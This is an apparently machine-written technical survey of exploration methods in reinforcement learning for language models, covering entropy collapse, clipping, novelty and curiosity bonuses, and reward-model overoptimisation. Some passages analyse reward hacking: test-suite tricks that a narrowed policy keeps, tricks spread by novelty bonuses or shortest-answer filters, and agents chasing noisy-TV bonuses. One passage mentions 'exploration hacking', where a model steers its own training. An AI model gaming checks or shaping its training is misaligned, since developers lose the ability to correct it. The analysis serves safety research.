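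The covariance weights each token by its probability. When the update favours tokens that are already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. For the two pushes in the example above, the formula gives −0.20 and +0.07, which match the exact entropy changes to two decimal places.

Under policy-gradient training, a token's logit changes in proportion to its advantage, so entropy falls when the tokens the model already prefers also tend to have higher advantages. Cui and colleagues report that the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage stayed mostly positive throughout training and closely matched the measured changes in entropy.

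They also fitted a relation between entropy and the score R on test problems:

R = −a·e^H + b

Here a and b are constants they estimate from the data. At zero entropy the formula gives b − a, which they interpret as a predictable ceiling on performance. When H is small, e^H is close to 1 + H, so equal drops in entropy go with nearly equal gains in score. According to a June 2025 blog summary of the paper, the runs covered eleven models from four families and three training algorithms, all without a KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain.

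The fit describes runs without entropy control, so it does not show that preserving more entropy would raise the final score. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods of controlling entropy and found that preserving more of it did not consistently improve accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early on, yet its 7B model (seven billion parameters) still solved 71.0% of the problems in MATH500, compared with 77.2% for the best 7B model in the comparison. Low entropy is a sign that the policy has stopped exploring, but the policy may have settled on either a good or a bad solution.

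### Entropy token by token

Xu and colleagues estimate how much each sampled token contributes to the change in entropy. For a token with probability p and advantage A, at learning rate η, the estimate is

ΔH ≈ −η · A · (1 − p)² · (log p + H)

The sign depends on the advantage and on whether p is above or below e^(−H). At the position in the example, that threshold is 0.39, so only the token at 0.70 is above it.

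| | Token above the threshold | Token below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

During GRPO training of the 7B mathematics model, the contributions that lowered entropy consistently outweighed those that raised it. Entropy fell from 0.25 to nearly zero, with most of the drop in the first 50 steps.

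Their remedy, On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization (OPEFO), rebalances the entropy-lowering and entropy-raising updates in every batch. Let D be the total size of the entropy-lowering contributions and U the total size of the entropy-raising ones. The method computes λ = (D − U)/(D + U), then multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the entropy-lowering ones by 1 − λ. If D is 3 and U is 1, λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5. The balance is only approximate because the estimate treats every logit as a separate parameter, whereas in a real network each weight affects many tokens.

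### Countermeasures and their effects

The oldest countermeasure is an entropy bonus, which adds the model's entropy, multiplied by a weight α, to the training objective. The bonus encourages randomness at every position in the text. A language model chooses from many thousands of tokens, and at most positions nearly all of them are wrong, so much of the extra randomness produces errors instead of new ideas. The weight is also hard to set. In Xu and colleagues' run with a fixed weight of 0.01, entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps, and responses became much longer. Adaptive versions change the weight during training to keep entropy above a floor. One floor in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) was 0.3657, the model's entropy before training.

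*DAPO* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, changes the clipping rule instead. The rule compares a token's new probability with its probability under the policy that produced the rollouts. With the usual bound of 0.2, raising a token's probability by more than 20% does not improve the training objective any further. A token at 0.01 can then rise only to about 0.012 per batch of rollouts, while a token at 0.9 is not restricted, because its limit of 1.08 is above the maximum probability of 1. DAPO raises the upper bound to 0.28. At the maximum rate, a token would need about 16 batches to get from 0.01 to 0.5, compared with 22 under the old bound. The lower bound stays at 0.2, because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

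The higher bound kept entropy up, and the score on the 2024 AIME rose from 36% to 38%, a small part of DAPO's total improvement over GRPO from 30% to 50%. The largest single gain, from 42% to 50%, came with discarding groups in which the rollouts are all right or all wrong and sampling more prompts until the batch is full.

Clipping is not the main cause of entropy collapse. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms that removing the upper clipping bound raises entropy and removing the lower one reduces it. But Xu and colleagues also ran GRPO with only one update per batch of rollouts, and entropy collapsed in almost the same way. Clipping never takes effect in that setup, because the policy has not changed since it produced the rollouts.

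Cui and colleagues target the few tokens with the highest covariance. Their Clip-Cov method drops the updates for some of these tokens, and their KL-Cov method applies a KL penalty to them. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses Clip-Cov as a baseline and gives the method's original setting as two tokens in ten thousand. The documentation page *Recipe: Entropy Mechanism*, from the training library verl, reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7B model and 6.4% for a 32B model.

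Xu and colleagues compared most of these methods on the 7B mathematics model. The third column is average accuracy on six mathematics tests. The last column is pass@32 on the 2025 AIME, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 32 attempts.

| Method | Updates per batch | Average accuracy (%) | Pass@32, AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 45.5 | 38.4 |
| Entropy bonus | 8 | 47.8 | 33.6 |
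| Raised upper bound | 8 | 49.8 | 37.6 |
| KL-Cov | 8 | 50.5 | 40.9 |
| Clip-Cov | 8 | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| GRPO | 1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| OPEFO | 1 | 52.4 | 43.3 |

The fair comparison for OPEFO is with GRPO at one update per batch, which it beats by 2.3 points. Switching from eight updates per batch to one and raising the learning rate added 4.6 points, even though entropy still collapsed. The entropy bonus and the raised bound improved average accuracy but not pass@32, so their extra entropy did not lead to correct answers on more problems. All the scores are probably somewhat too high, because Xu and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its results on the same six tests.

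### Aiming exploration at decisions

If only a few tokens determine the course of a solution, it makes sense to concentrate exploration on them. Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the training update only to high-entropy tokens. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAEC* that dropping the other tokens may discard useful information, so they weight positions instead. A position gets a high weight if the model is uncertain among its plausible tokens and its top two candidates are close. An entropy bonus then acts mainly on the high-weight positions, and an extra penalty applies if their average entropy drops below a set fraction of its initial level. In the case they examined, high weights fell on words such as "Therefore", "Since" and "Let", which often begin a new step of reasoning.

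They tested the method on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and five mathematics tests, both by average accuracy and by majority vote, which takes the most common answer from several attempts:

| Method | Majority vote (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.5 | 30.3 |
| Uniform entropy bonus | 37.0 | 31.1 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 38.7 | 32.4 |
| Position-aware calibration | 41.6 | 32.7 |

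The advantage in majority voting rests on few problems. Three of the five tests are years of the AIME with 30 problems each, and nine more correct answers on those account for nearly all of the 6.1-point lead over GRPO. Another result more directly supports aiming the bonus at selected positions. When Yang, Liu and colleagues changed the threshold so that many more positions received substantial weight, the majority-vote score dropped to 36.6%, slightly below the uniform bonus's score.

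Tokens may be the wrong unit for measuring exploration when a model acts in an environment. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a phone-operating model that had to change a file's extension. In sixteen ordinary samples, the model tapped slightly different points on the filename, so the tokens differed but the effect was the same. The model could change the extension only through a menu beside the filename.

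In Strategy-Guided Exploration, the model first writes a short strategy and then acts on it. During training, it samples the strategy at a high temperature and the rest of its output at a lower one. Some attempts also start from a strategy that failed earlier, which the model is told to criticise before proposing another, and others start from one that succeeded. On the phone task, the samples then spread over several parts of the screen, including the menu.

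Szot and colleagues tested this in programming, phone control, tool use and a simulated household. These are success rates on new tasks:

| Environment | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | Strategy-Guided Exploration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13.5 | 22.0 | 29.2 |
| Phone control | 16.7 | 21.9 | 36.7 |
| Household | 42.6 | 46.0 | 60.8 |
| Tool use | 47.8 | 49.3 | 66.6 |

The model also had to state a strategy in the GRPO runs, so the gain comes from the mixed temperatures and the reflection on earlier attempts. The method depends on a model that can plan, and success stayed close to zero with a 600-million-parameter model. Szot and colleagues also found DAPO's raised clipping bound "broadly harmful" in all four environments and left it out, so a setting that helps in mathematics may not suit models trained to act.

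### New solutions or sharper sampling

Researchers test whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. They use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With k = 1 it measures reliability, and with a large k it measures how many problems the model can solve at least occasionally.

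Suppose a base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set on any given attempt. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@128 is over 99%. Training then raises the chance to 90% on four-fifths of the problems and reduces it to zero on the rest. Pass@1 rises to 72%, but pass@128 falls to 80% because the trained model can no longer solve a fifth of the problems.

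In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models caught up with or overtook them at large k. Yue and colleagues concluded that training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent.

A model given many attempts at a problem can guess the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked mathematical solutions by hand and included programming problems, where passing a set of tests by luck is much harder.

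One of the two main replies from supporters of discovery is that many runs are too short. A theoretical analysis by Yao and colleagues (2025), described in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), divides training into two stages. At first the policy mostly samples and reinforces options that already work fairly well, while the probability of the best option barely changes. Prolonged sampling finds the best option and raises its probability only after those gains level off, so the policy must keep some variety for a long time. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which trains models for unusually long periods, adopts DAPO's raised bound for this reason. Hu and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues in which models trained with reinforcement learning produced solutions that were absent from the base model.

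The other reply is that reinforcement learning can combine known skills in new ways, provided the model has those skills first. Hu and colleagues find evidence for this in artificial tasks where researchers control everything the model has seen. Models that first imitated simple component skills and then underwent reinforcement learning succeeded on unfamiliar problems, while models that imitated complete worked solutions before the same training did not. After reinforcement learning, a growing share of the remaining errors also came from the component skills rather than from combining them.

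Results from 2026 are mixed on whether training can take a model past what its base model can solve in many attempts. In Szot and colleagues' programming environment, the base model solved 69% of the training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts, and doubling the number of attempts did not raise this ceiling. Strategy-Guided Exploration reached 73% on a single attempt, while the best competing training method reached 64%. Strategy-Guided Exploration also passed the base model's ceiling on a single attempt in the household environment, but not in the other two. Two other methods, adding an entropy term to the advantage (from *Reasoning with Exploration*, 2025) and rewarding novel outputs, increased token entropy but did not pass the ceiling in any environment.

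This is good evidence that training can go beyond what the base model finds by independent sampling, but weaker evidence that the base model lacked the ability. The reflection step gave the model information from earlier attempts, such as a failed strategy and, in programming, its test output. The base model could also revise its code after seeing a program's output, but only within a single attempt, since each of its 2,048 attempts started afresh. The base model might have solved some of the extra problems with the same help.

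In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) widen the search by sometimes giving the model an unfamiliar start. In a fifth of cases, it has to continue a partial solution from a smaller, weaker model of a different family. This kept entropy higher than ordinary GRPO did early in training, but the gap later narrowed. They report that the advantage over GRPO grew with k, which means the policy lost fewer of its alternatives. An advantage over GRPO at large k does not necessarily mean the method outperforms the base model.

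Part of the dispute is about degree. Softmax gives every text some probability, so in principle a base model can already produce any solution. By that standard, raising a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in two counts as sharpening, even though no one would have found it by sampling the base model. For ordinary runs on mathematics, the evidence favours Yue and colleagues. The clearest exceptions come from training that runs for much longer or changes what the policy samples.

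### Correcting the reward after the policy has narrowed

Narrowing affects safety because developers often discover a flaw in a reward only after training on it. Suppose a policy has learned a trick for passing a test suite and uses it in 99.9% of its rollouts, while the other 0.1% are honest solutions. The developers then repair the tests so that the trick scores 0 and an honest solution scores 1. With groups of sixteen rollouts, 98.4% of groups contain only the trick. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group with identical rewards, so those groups do not discourage the trick.

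How serious this is depends on how far the policy has narrowed. DAPO's training used 512 prompts per step with sixteen rollouts each. If about one rollout in a thousand were honest, about eight groups per step would contain an honest solution, and each honest solution would get a large positive advantage, so the policy could recover. If honest solutions had fallen to one in a million, one would appear about every 120 steps. Penalising the trick directly would make it less common, but without samples of honest work, training would have nothing better to reinforce.

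This argument follows from how the update works, but none of the experiments described above tests it, since none changed the reward partway through a run. It relies on responses within a group becoming nearly identical, which the DAPO researchers did observe in some groups under ordinary GRPO. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* also reports a run that did not recover under an unchanged reward. A 7B model trained with Clip-Cov solved 60.8% of MATH500 at step 3,600 but 0.2% at step 4,000, as its responses grew to the length limit and stopped giving a final answer. Accuracy then stayed near zero, and most updates around the collapse contained no differences in reward to learn from.

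To correct a policy that has narrowed, developers can return to a checkpoint from before the narrowing, train on written examples of the behaviour they want, or raise the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 2, a token with a probability of 0.1% beside a single dominant alternative is sampled about 3% of the time, but errors also become more common at every other position. An entropy bonus during the original training preserves more alternatives, including exploits, but later experiments in small gridworlds show that it does not reliably lead a learner out of unsafe behaviour. The loss of variety that hinders correction can also protect good behaviour, because a policy that has narrowed to honest solutions seldom samples an exploit.

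The policy generates its own training data, so a sufficiently capable model could also influence what it learns through how it explores. The conference abstract *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that current models do not pursue this on their own.

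## Bonuses for novelty and uncertainty

Raising the temperature or the entropy makes a learner's choices more random but doesn't steer them towards the options the learner knows least about. Other methods do steer them, by giving extra credit, called a bonus, for options the learner has rarely tried or whose results it can't yet predict. Such bonuses can lead a learner to rewards that random choice would almost never reach. But they also add a second score to the proxy reward, and a learner can earn a large bonus without doing anything useful.

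### Upper confidence bounds

The upper confidence bound (UCB) method adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, and the bonus is larger for arms with few pulls. The rule in Cesa-Bianchi's slides *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* starts by pulling each arm once. In every later round t, it pulls the arm with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where n is the number of times the learner has pulled that arm. In the earlier bandit example, arm 1 always gives 1/2 and arm 2 gives 1 with probability 3/4. If the first pull of arm 2 gives 0, the next rounds go as follows:

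| Round | Arm 1: average + bonus | Arm 2: average + bonus | Arm pulled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 + 1.48 = 1.98 | 0 + 1.48 = 1.48 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 + 1.18 = 1.68 | 0 + 1.67 = 1.67 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.50 + 1.04 = 1.54 | 0 + 1.79 = 1.79 | 2 |

The learner returns to the better arm in round 5, much sooner than the epsilon-greedy and softmax learners usually did.

An arm's bonus shrinks as the learner pulls it and slowly grows while the learner pulls other arms, so the learner never abandons an arm. Once the averages are accurate, a learner using UCB pulls the worse arm about 100 times in the first thousand rounds and about 210 times in the first ten thousand, for a regret of about 25 and 53. Epsilon-greedy choice with ε = 0.1 has a regret of 12.5 and 125 over the same periods, so UCB has more regret at first and much less later.

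Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that this regret is at most (8K/Δ) ln T + 5K after T rounds, where K is the number of arms and Δ is the gap between the means of the best and second-best arms. In the example this bound is 64 ln T + 10, or about 450 after a thousand rounds. It becomes informative only after about two thousand rounds, because before then it exceeds the loss from always pulling the worse arm, which is 250 after a thousand rounds.

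Like epsilon-greedy choice, UCB keeps returning to options that have always failed. If one arm gives an average reward of 3/4 and another always gives 0, UCB would pull the second arm about 18 times in a thousand rounds, which matters if each failure does real harm.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses random draws instead of a bonus. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean payout. In each round it draws one value from each distribution, pulls the arm with the highest draw and updates that arm's distribution. It therefore pulls each arm with the probability that the arm is the best, given the evidence so far. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the method this way.

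Suppose the learner knows that arm 1 pays 1/2 and initially treats every payout probability for arm 2 as equally likely:

| Results from arm 2 so far | Chance of pulling arm 2 next |
|---|---|
| 1 failure | 25% |
| 10 failures, no successes | 0.05% |
| 15 successes, 5 failures | 99% |

With Thompson sampling, exploration fades as the distributions narrow, and the learner stops trying a clearly inferior arm sooner than it would with UCB. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) also applies the method to problems such as finding the shortest path, where the result of one action gives information about others, so the learner doesn't have to test every option separately.

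### Counting visits

In a video game, a learner has to explore states as well as actions. Count-based methods add a bonus to the reward in each state, commonly 1/n or 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to that state so far. On the hundredth visit, these bonuses are 0.01 and 0.1. Over ten thousand visits, the first adds up to about 10 and the second to about 200.

Plain counts fail when the learner almost never sees exactly the same screen twice. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) introduced the pseudo-count as a substitute. A model estimates the probability p of seeing a state, trains on that state once more and then gives it a higher probability p′. The formula, which *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes out, is

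pseudo-count = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

If the probability jumps from 0.010 to 0.019, the state is new to the model and the pseudo-count is about 1. If it rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is 99. A state the learner has never visited can have a high pseudo-count if it resembles familiar ones.

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, became the usual test for exploration bonuses because its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a learner with a pseudo-count bonus explored 15 rooms.

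### Prediction error and the noisy television

Curiosity methods pay the learner for being surprised. A network f predicts the features φ of the next observation from the current observation x and the action a, and the bonus is its squared error:

bonus = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

The network trains on what the learner sees, so the bonus fades wherever the network learns to predict what comes next. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 environments. With the best-performing features, the agents scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, even though they weren't trained on the game score. This is probably because game designers tend to put new sights where they want players to go. In a few games, the agents did worse than the random agent.

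The bonus doesn't fade where outcomes are truly random. For a fair coin with sides labelled 0 and 1, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every flip. If a designer gives the bonus a weight of only 0.01 and uses a discount factor of 0.99, flipping the coin indefinitely is worth 0.0025/(1 − 0.99) = 0.25. A goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode is worth less than that if it is more than about 138 steps away, so an agent that maximises its total discounted reward will keep flipping the coin instead.

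Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a screen of static that a curious agent would watch endlessly. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to work by Schmidhuber in 1991. The *Large-Scale Study* tested it in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the far end. The agent never found the goal without a bonus, but with the curiosity bonus it usually learned to reach the goal every time. The experimenters then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

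An agent that collects the exploration bonus from random channels is reward hacking. The bonus is a proxy for information that could help with the task, and random channels provide none. The designers' reward for reaching the goal was correct, so the fault lay entirely in the exploration method.

Schmidhuber's early remedy was to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error, so that static stops earning a bonus once the network stops getting better at predicting it. Burda and colleagues note that such methods require a lot of computation and are hard to scale. Another remedy restricts the features to things the agent can affect. This filters out a television that changes by itself, but not one that the agent controls with a remote.

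### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) changes what the network has to predict:

1. A target network with random, fixed weights turns each observation into a list of numbers.
2. A predictor network trains to reproduce those numbers on the observations the agent has collected.
3. The bonus is the predictor's squared error on the current observation.

The target's output is meaningless but always the same for a given observation, so the predictor doesn't have to predict a random outcome. Prediction error is high on unfamiliar observations and falls as the predictor trains on similar ones.

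On Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues report an average score of 8,152 with RND, against 2,497 with no bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. Agents given a bonus based on their error in predicting the next observation scored 400 and ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so near a doorway the network couldn't predict which room the next step would show. Moving between the rooms therefore kept earning a bonus, as watching a television with randomly changing channels would.

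RND reduces the problem without removing it. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) put an agent in a maze with a television it could watch at any time, and RND still gave its highest bonuses for watching, probably because every new screen of static is an observation the predictor hasn't seen. The input to the bonus therefore matters. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), which returns to rewarding improvements in prediction, tests RND in a grid where half the cells show random pixels. One version of RND receives the agent's location and another receives the pixels, since only the pixels contain noise.

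The opposite failure is a bonus that fades too soon. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) notes that the predictor can eventually generalise so well that the novelty signal disappears.

RND can also draw an agent towards danger. Burda and colleagues report that once their agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept jumping over a moving skull, stepping between laser gates and getting on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that these dangerous states stay novel because they are hard to reach and so rare in the agent's experience. A robot with this kind of bonus could be drawn to the edge of a staircase for the same reason.

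Burda and colleagues further reduced the penalty for taking risks by letting the novelty return continue past "game over", because otherwise an agent attempting a difficult manoeuvre might become too cautious. An agent that died then lost novelty reward only while it replayed familiar rooms. They kept the game score separate and stopped counting it at death, since an agent could otherwise collect an early reward, die on purpose and collect it again.

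### Novel garbage in language models

A novelty bonus for a language model usually compares whole responses. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVER, a method with two measures of novelty: how little the wording of a response overlaps with the other rollouts in its group, and the share of its formulas that appear in no other rollout. Both measures compare a response with its current group rather than with past behaviour, so the bonus fades only if the rollouts become alike or the developers reduce its weight.

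They tried giving the bonus on all rollouts and on wrong answers only. Both made responses extremely long, because longer texts scored as more diverse, and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, also found that a bonus on all rollouts made training unstable, because a model could raise its reward by generating "novel garbage".

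Even a small novelty bonus can strongly reinforce wrong answers, because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. DIVER caps its bonus at 0.65 and multiplies it by 0.1, so it adds at most 0.065 to a reward that is 1 for a correct answer. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are wrong, seven get a bonus of 0.03 and one gets 0.06. The unusual one then gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct answer among eight would get without any bonus. On hard problems, where most groups contain no correct answer, training would reinforce unusual wrong answers as strongly as it normally reinforces a lone correct one.

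### Paying novelty only to correct answers

Conditional shaping restricts the bonus to answers that pass the checker:

reward = correctness + λ × novelty × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0)

Here λ sets the weight of the bonus. Garbage output that fails the check earns no bonus, and a group with only wrong answers again gives no learning signal. In DIVER's experiments, this version avoided both the growth in length and the loss of accuracy. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the variant combining both measures averaged 43.1% on six mathematics tests, compared with 40.7% for GRPO with DAPO's raised clipping bound.

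DIVER also did better with many attempts. On the 2024 AIME, it solved 86.7% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, while the base model solved 80.0% and the GRPO baseline 76.7%. Its lead over the base model is two problems out of 30, which lucky guesses could explain.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that their bonus can't change which policy is best. The bonus at each token is the change in diversity, and under a classic theorem, adding changes of this kind to the reward leaves the best policy the same. For tasks that end, however, the theorem requires the quantity, here diversity, to be zero at the end. In DIVER, the changes add up to the diversity of the finished response, which training adds to the reward, so the more unusual of two equally correct answers scores higher. The protection therefore comes from the correctness condition and the bonus's small weight, not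 from the theorem.

That condition relies on the checker, so a response that passes a test suite through a trick counts as correct and qualifies for the novelty bonus. The same arithmetic suggests that the bonus could help a rare trick spread. Suppose all eight rollouts pass, seven of them honest with a bonus of 0.03 and one a trick with a bonus of 0.06. Without the bonus, the rewards are identical and the group has no effect. The bonus gives the trick an advantage of +2.65 and each honest solution an advantage of −0.38.

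The effect reverses once the trick is common, because honest solutions are then unusual. A novelty bonus would therefore tend to keep both behaviours in the policy. These are inferences from the formula, since neither paper trained a model against a checker known to be exploitable.

### Exploration-Distillation

Another weakness of conditional shaping is that a correctness reward measures only a narrow part of what a language model can do. Punjwani and Goldblum point out that a model could forget most of Wikipedia and still score well on mathematics. If the search for novelty damages other abilities, the reward neither reveals the damage nor helps correct it.

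Their method, Exploration-Distillation, gives the exploring to a separate copy of the model. One round has four stages:

1. The explorer starts as a copy of the current model and trains with DAPO plus an RND bonus on correct answers. The predictor and target networks read the language model's internal activations, averaged over the response.
2. A filter keeps responses that have the correct final answer, finish within a token limit and contain no repetition loops. It then keeps only the shortest one for each problem, up to 500 in total.
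3. The student, another copy of the current model, learns to imitate those responses.
4. The student trains with DAPO on correctness alone.

The student can start another round, and several explorers can run in parallel and pool their responses. Over four rounds, the weight of the novelty bonus falls from 0.75 to 0.25.

Punjwani and Goldblum tested Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-3B. Each run had 300 reinforcement learning steps, with four problems per step and sixteen rollouts per problem. Exploration-Distillation spent 200 of those steps on explorers and 100 on the student. These are average percentages on five mathematics tests, for one attempt (pass@1) and for 64 attempts (pass@64):

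| Method | Qwen 1.7B, pass@1 | Qwen 1.7B, pass@64 | Qwen 4B, pass@1 | Qwen 4B, pass@64 | Ministral 3B, pass@1 | Ministral 3B, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.4 | 73.8 | 61.1 | 79.9 | 28.0 | 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 81.1 | 29.6 | 60.1 |
| DAPO, four times the steps | 47.3 | 76.2 | 63.6 | 82.8 | 30.9 | 62.4 |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.1 | 74.4 | 62.2 | 80.8 | 29.2 | 59.2 |
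| Exploration-Distillation, one round | 48.9 | 77.8 | 64.7 | 84.5 | 32.2 | 64.6 |
| Exploration-Distillation, several rounds | 51.8 | 83.0 | 66.5 | 87.6 | 34.8 | 72.6 |

One round beat DAPO run for four times as many steps on all three models. With several rounds, the lead over ordinary DAPO was 4 to 6 points with one attempt per problem and 6 to 12 points with 64 attempts. The larger gain with 64 attempts means that the student solved a wider range of problems at least occasionally. With the total budget fixed, the gains on the 1.7B model levelled off at about three explorers and four rounds.

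Both the filter and the student's own reinforcement learning were needed to beat DAPO on the 2024 AIME. The 1.7B model scored 52.8% with both and 49.8% with either one removed, while DAPO scored 50.1%. When either of two other novelty measures replaced RND, the five-test average fell by at most 1.6 points and stayed above DAPO's. The listed weights for the explorer's bonus run from 0.25 to 2. A run with the weight set to zero would directly test how much the bonus adds beyond the filtering, imitation and fresh start.

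The explorer's excessive variety of answers did not carry over to the student. With a weight of 2, the 1.7B explorer gave an average of 23.6 different final answers per AIME problem, at most one of which could be right. The resulting student gave 7.9, close to the 8.5 under DAPO. Student accuracy peaked at a weight of about 0.5.

Adding the same bonus directly to DAPO slightly reduced mathematics accuracy on all three models. It also lowered scores on general tests of knowledge, logic and instruction following below those of the untrained base model. Exploration-Distillation avoided these losses. Punjwani and Goldblum call the losses modest and speculate that they would grow in larger runs.

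DIVER's results show that a bonus applied directly to the model is not always harmful. Its conditional bonus improved mathematics accuracy, and DIVER averaged 58.8% on three tests outside mathematics, compared with 55.2% for the GRPO baseline. DIVER's bonus is much smaller than the other paper's and shrinks during training, which may explain why the results differ, but the two papers also use different models and novelty measures.

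Each Exploration-Distillation run used only 19,200 rollouts, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used more than five million. The method's lead over DAPO might shrink or grow at that larger scale.

### What the filter lets through

The split appeals for safety mainly because the novelty bonus never updates the model that developers deploy. They can discard the explorer, which influences the student only through the responses it passes on. In a single round, the explorer produces 12,800 training rollouts and passes on at most 500 responses. People or monitoring software could check 500 responses far more thoroughly than every rollout of an ordinary run. The safety benefit is an inference from the design, because Punjwani and Goldblum measured accuracy, diversity and general ability, not reward hacking.

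The filter uses the same kind of correctness check as the reward, so an exploit that passes one would probably pass the other. The student would first imitate the exploit and then be rewarded for it in its own training. Punjwani and Goldblum's check compares final answers in mathematics, which is harder to exploit than a software test suite, but a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Punjwani and Goldblum found that the novelty bonus typically made responses less faithful, meaning that the reasoning supported the final answer less, although the effect was mild by the last round.

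Keeping the shortest correct response could increase the share of tricks in the training data, since a trick is often shorter than a real solution. Suppose 1% of passing responses are tricks, and each trick is shorter than any honest solution. If the filter chooses among sixteen passing responses per problem, it picks a trick for about 15% of problems. A student trained on 500 of the chosen responses would then learn from about 75 tricks.

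The filter is also a good place for a second, independent check, such as a hidden test suite or a review of the reasoning. The explorer's reward doesn't include that check, so training within a round doesn't push the explorer to fool it. Over several rounds, a weaker pressure to fool the check does arise, because each new explorer starts from a student that imitated whatever passed the filter.

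## Optimism and pessimism about a learned reward

When no program can check how good an output is, developers rely on a reward model. The model rates some outputs much more reliably than others, so developers have to decide whether training should encourage or discourage outputs whose ratings are uncertain.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Judges, who may be people or other AI models, see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers usually assume that the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a score r and

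P(judge prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If two responses have equal scores, the judge picks each half the time. If one scores 1 point higher, the judge picks it 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, 95% of the time. The reward model is a network that outputs one score per response. Training adjusts it to minimise the average of −log P over the judges' choices, where P is the probability that the network's scores give to the choice made. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the network scores the winner 1 point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner 1 point below. Adding the same number to every response's score doesn't change the loss, because the loss depends only on the differences between scores.

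The comparisons cover a tiny part of all possible text, mostly responses that a language model gave before reinforcement learning, and the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. A policy trained on that reward then writes answers longer than any the judges saw, where the rule no longer holds and no comparison corrects it.

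More search also finds more of the reward model's errors. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose one response in a thousand wrongly receives the reward model's top score. Such a response seldom appears among 16 samples, but at least one appears among 512 samples 40% of the time.

### Overoptimisation curves

Measuring this effect with human labelers would require a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in their place. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of responses. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its responses.

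Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gold scores followed two formulas:

- Best-of-N selection: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Both curves rise, peak and then fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, and the peak is at d = a/(2b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score would peak at about 1,400 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

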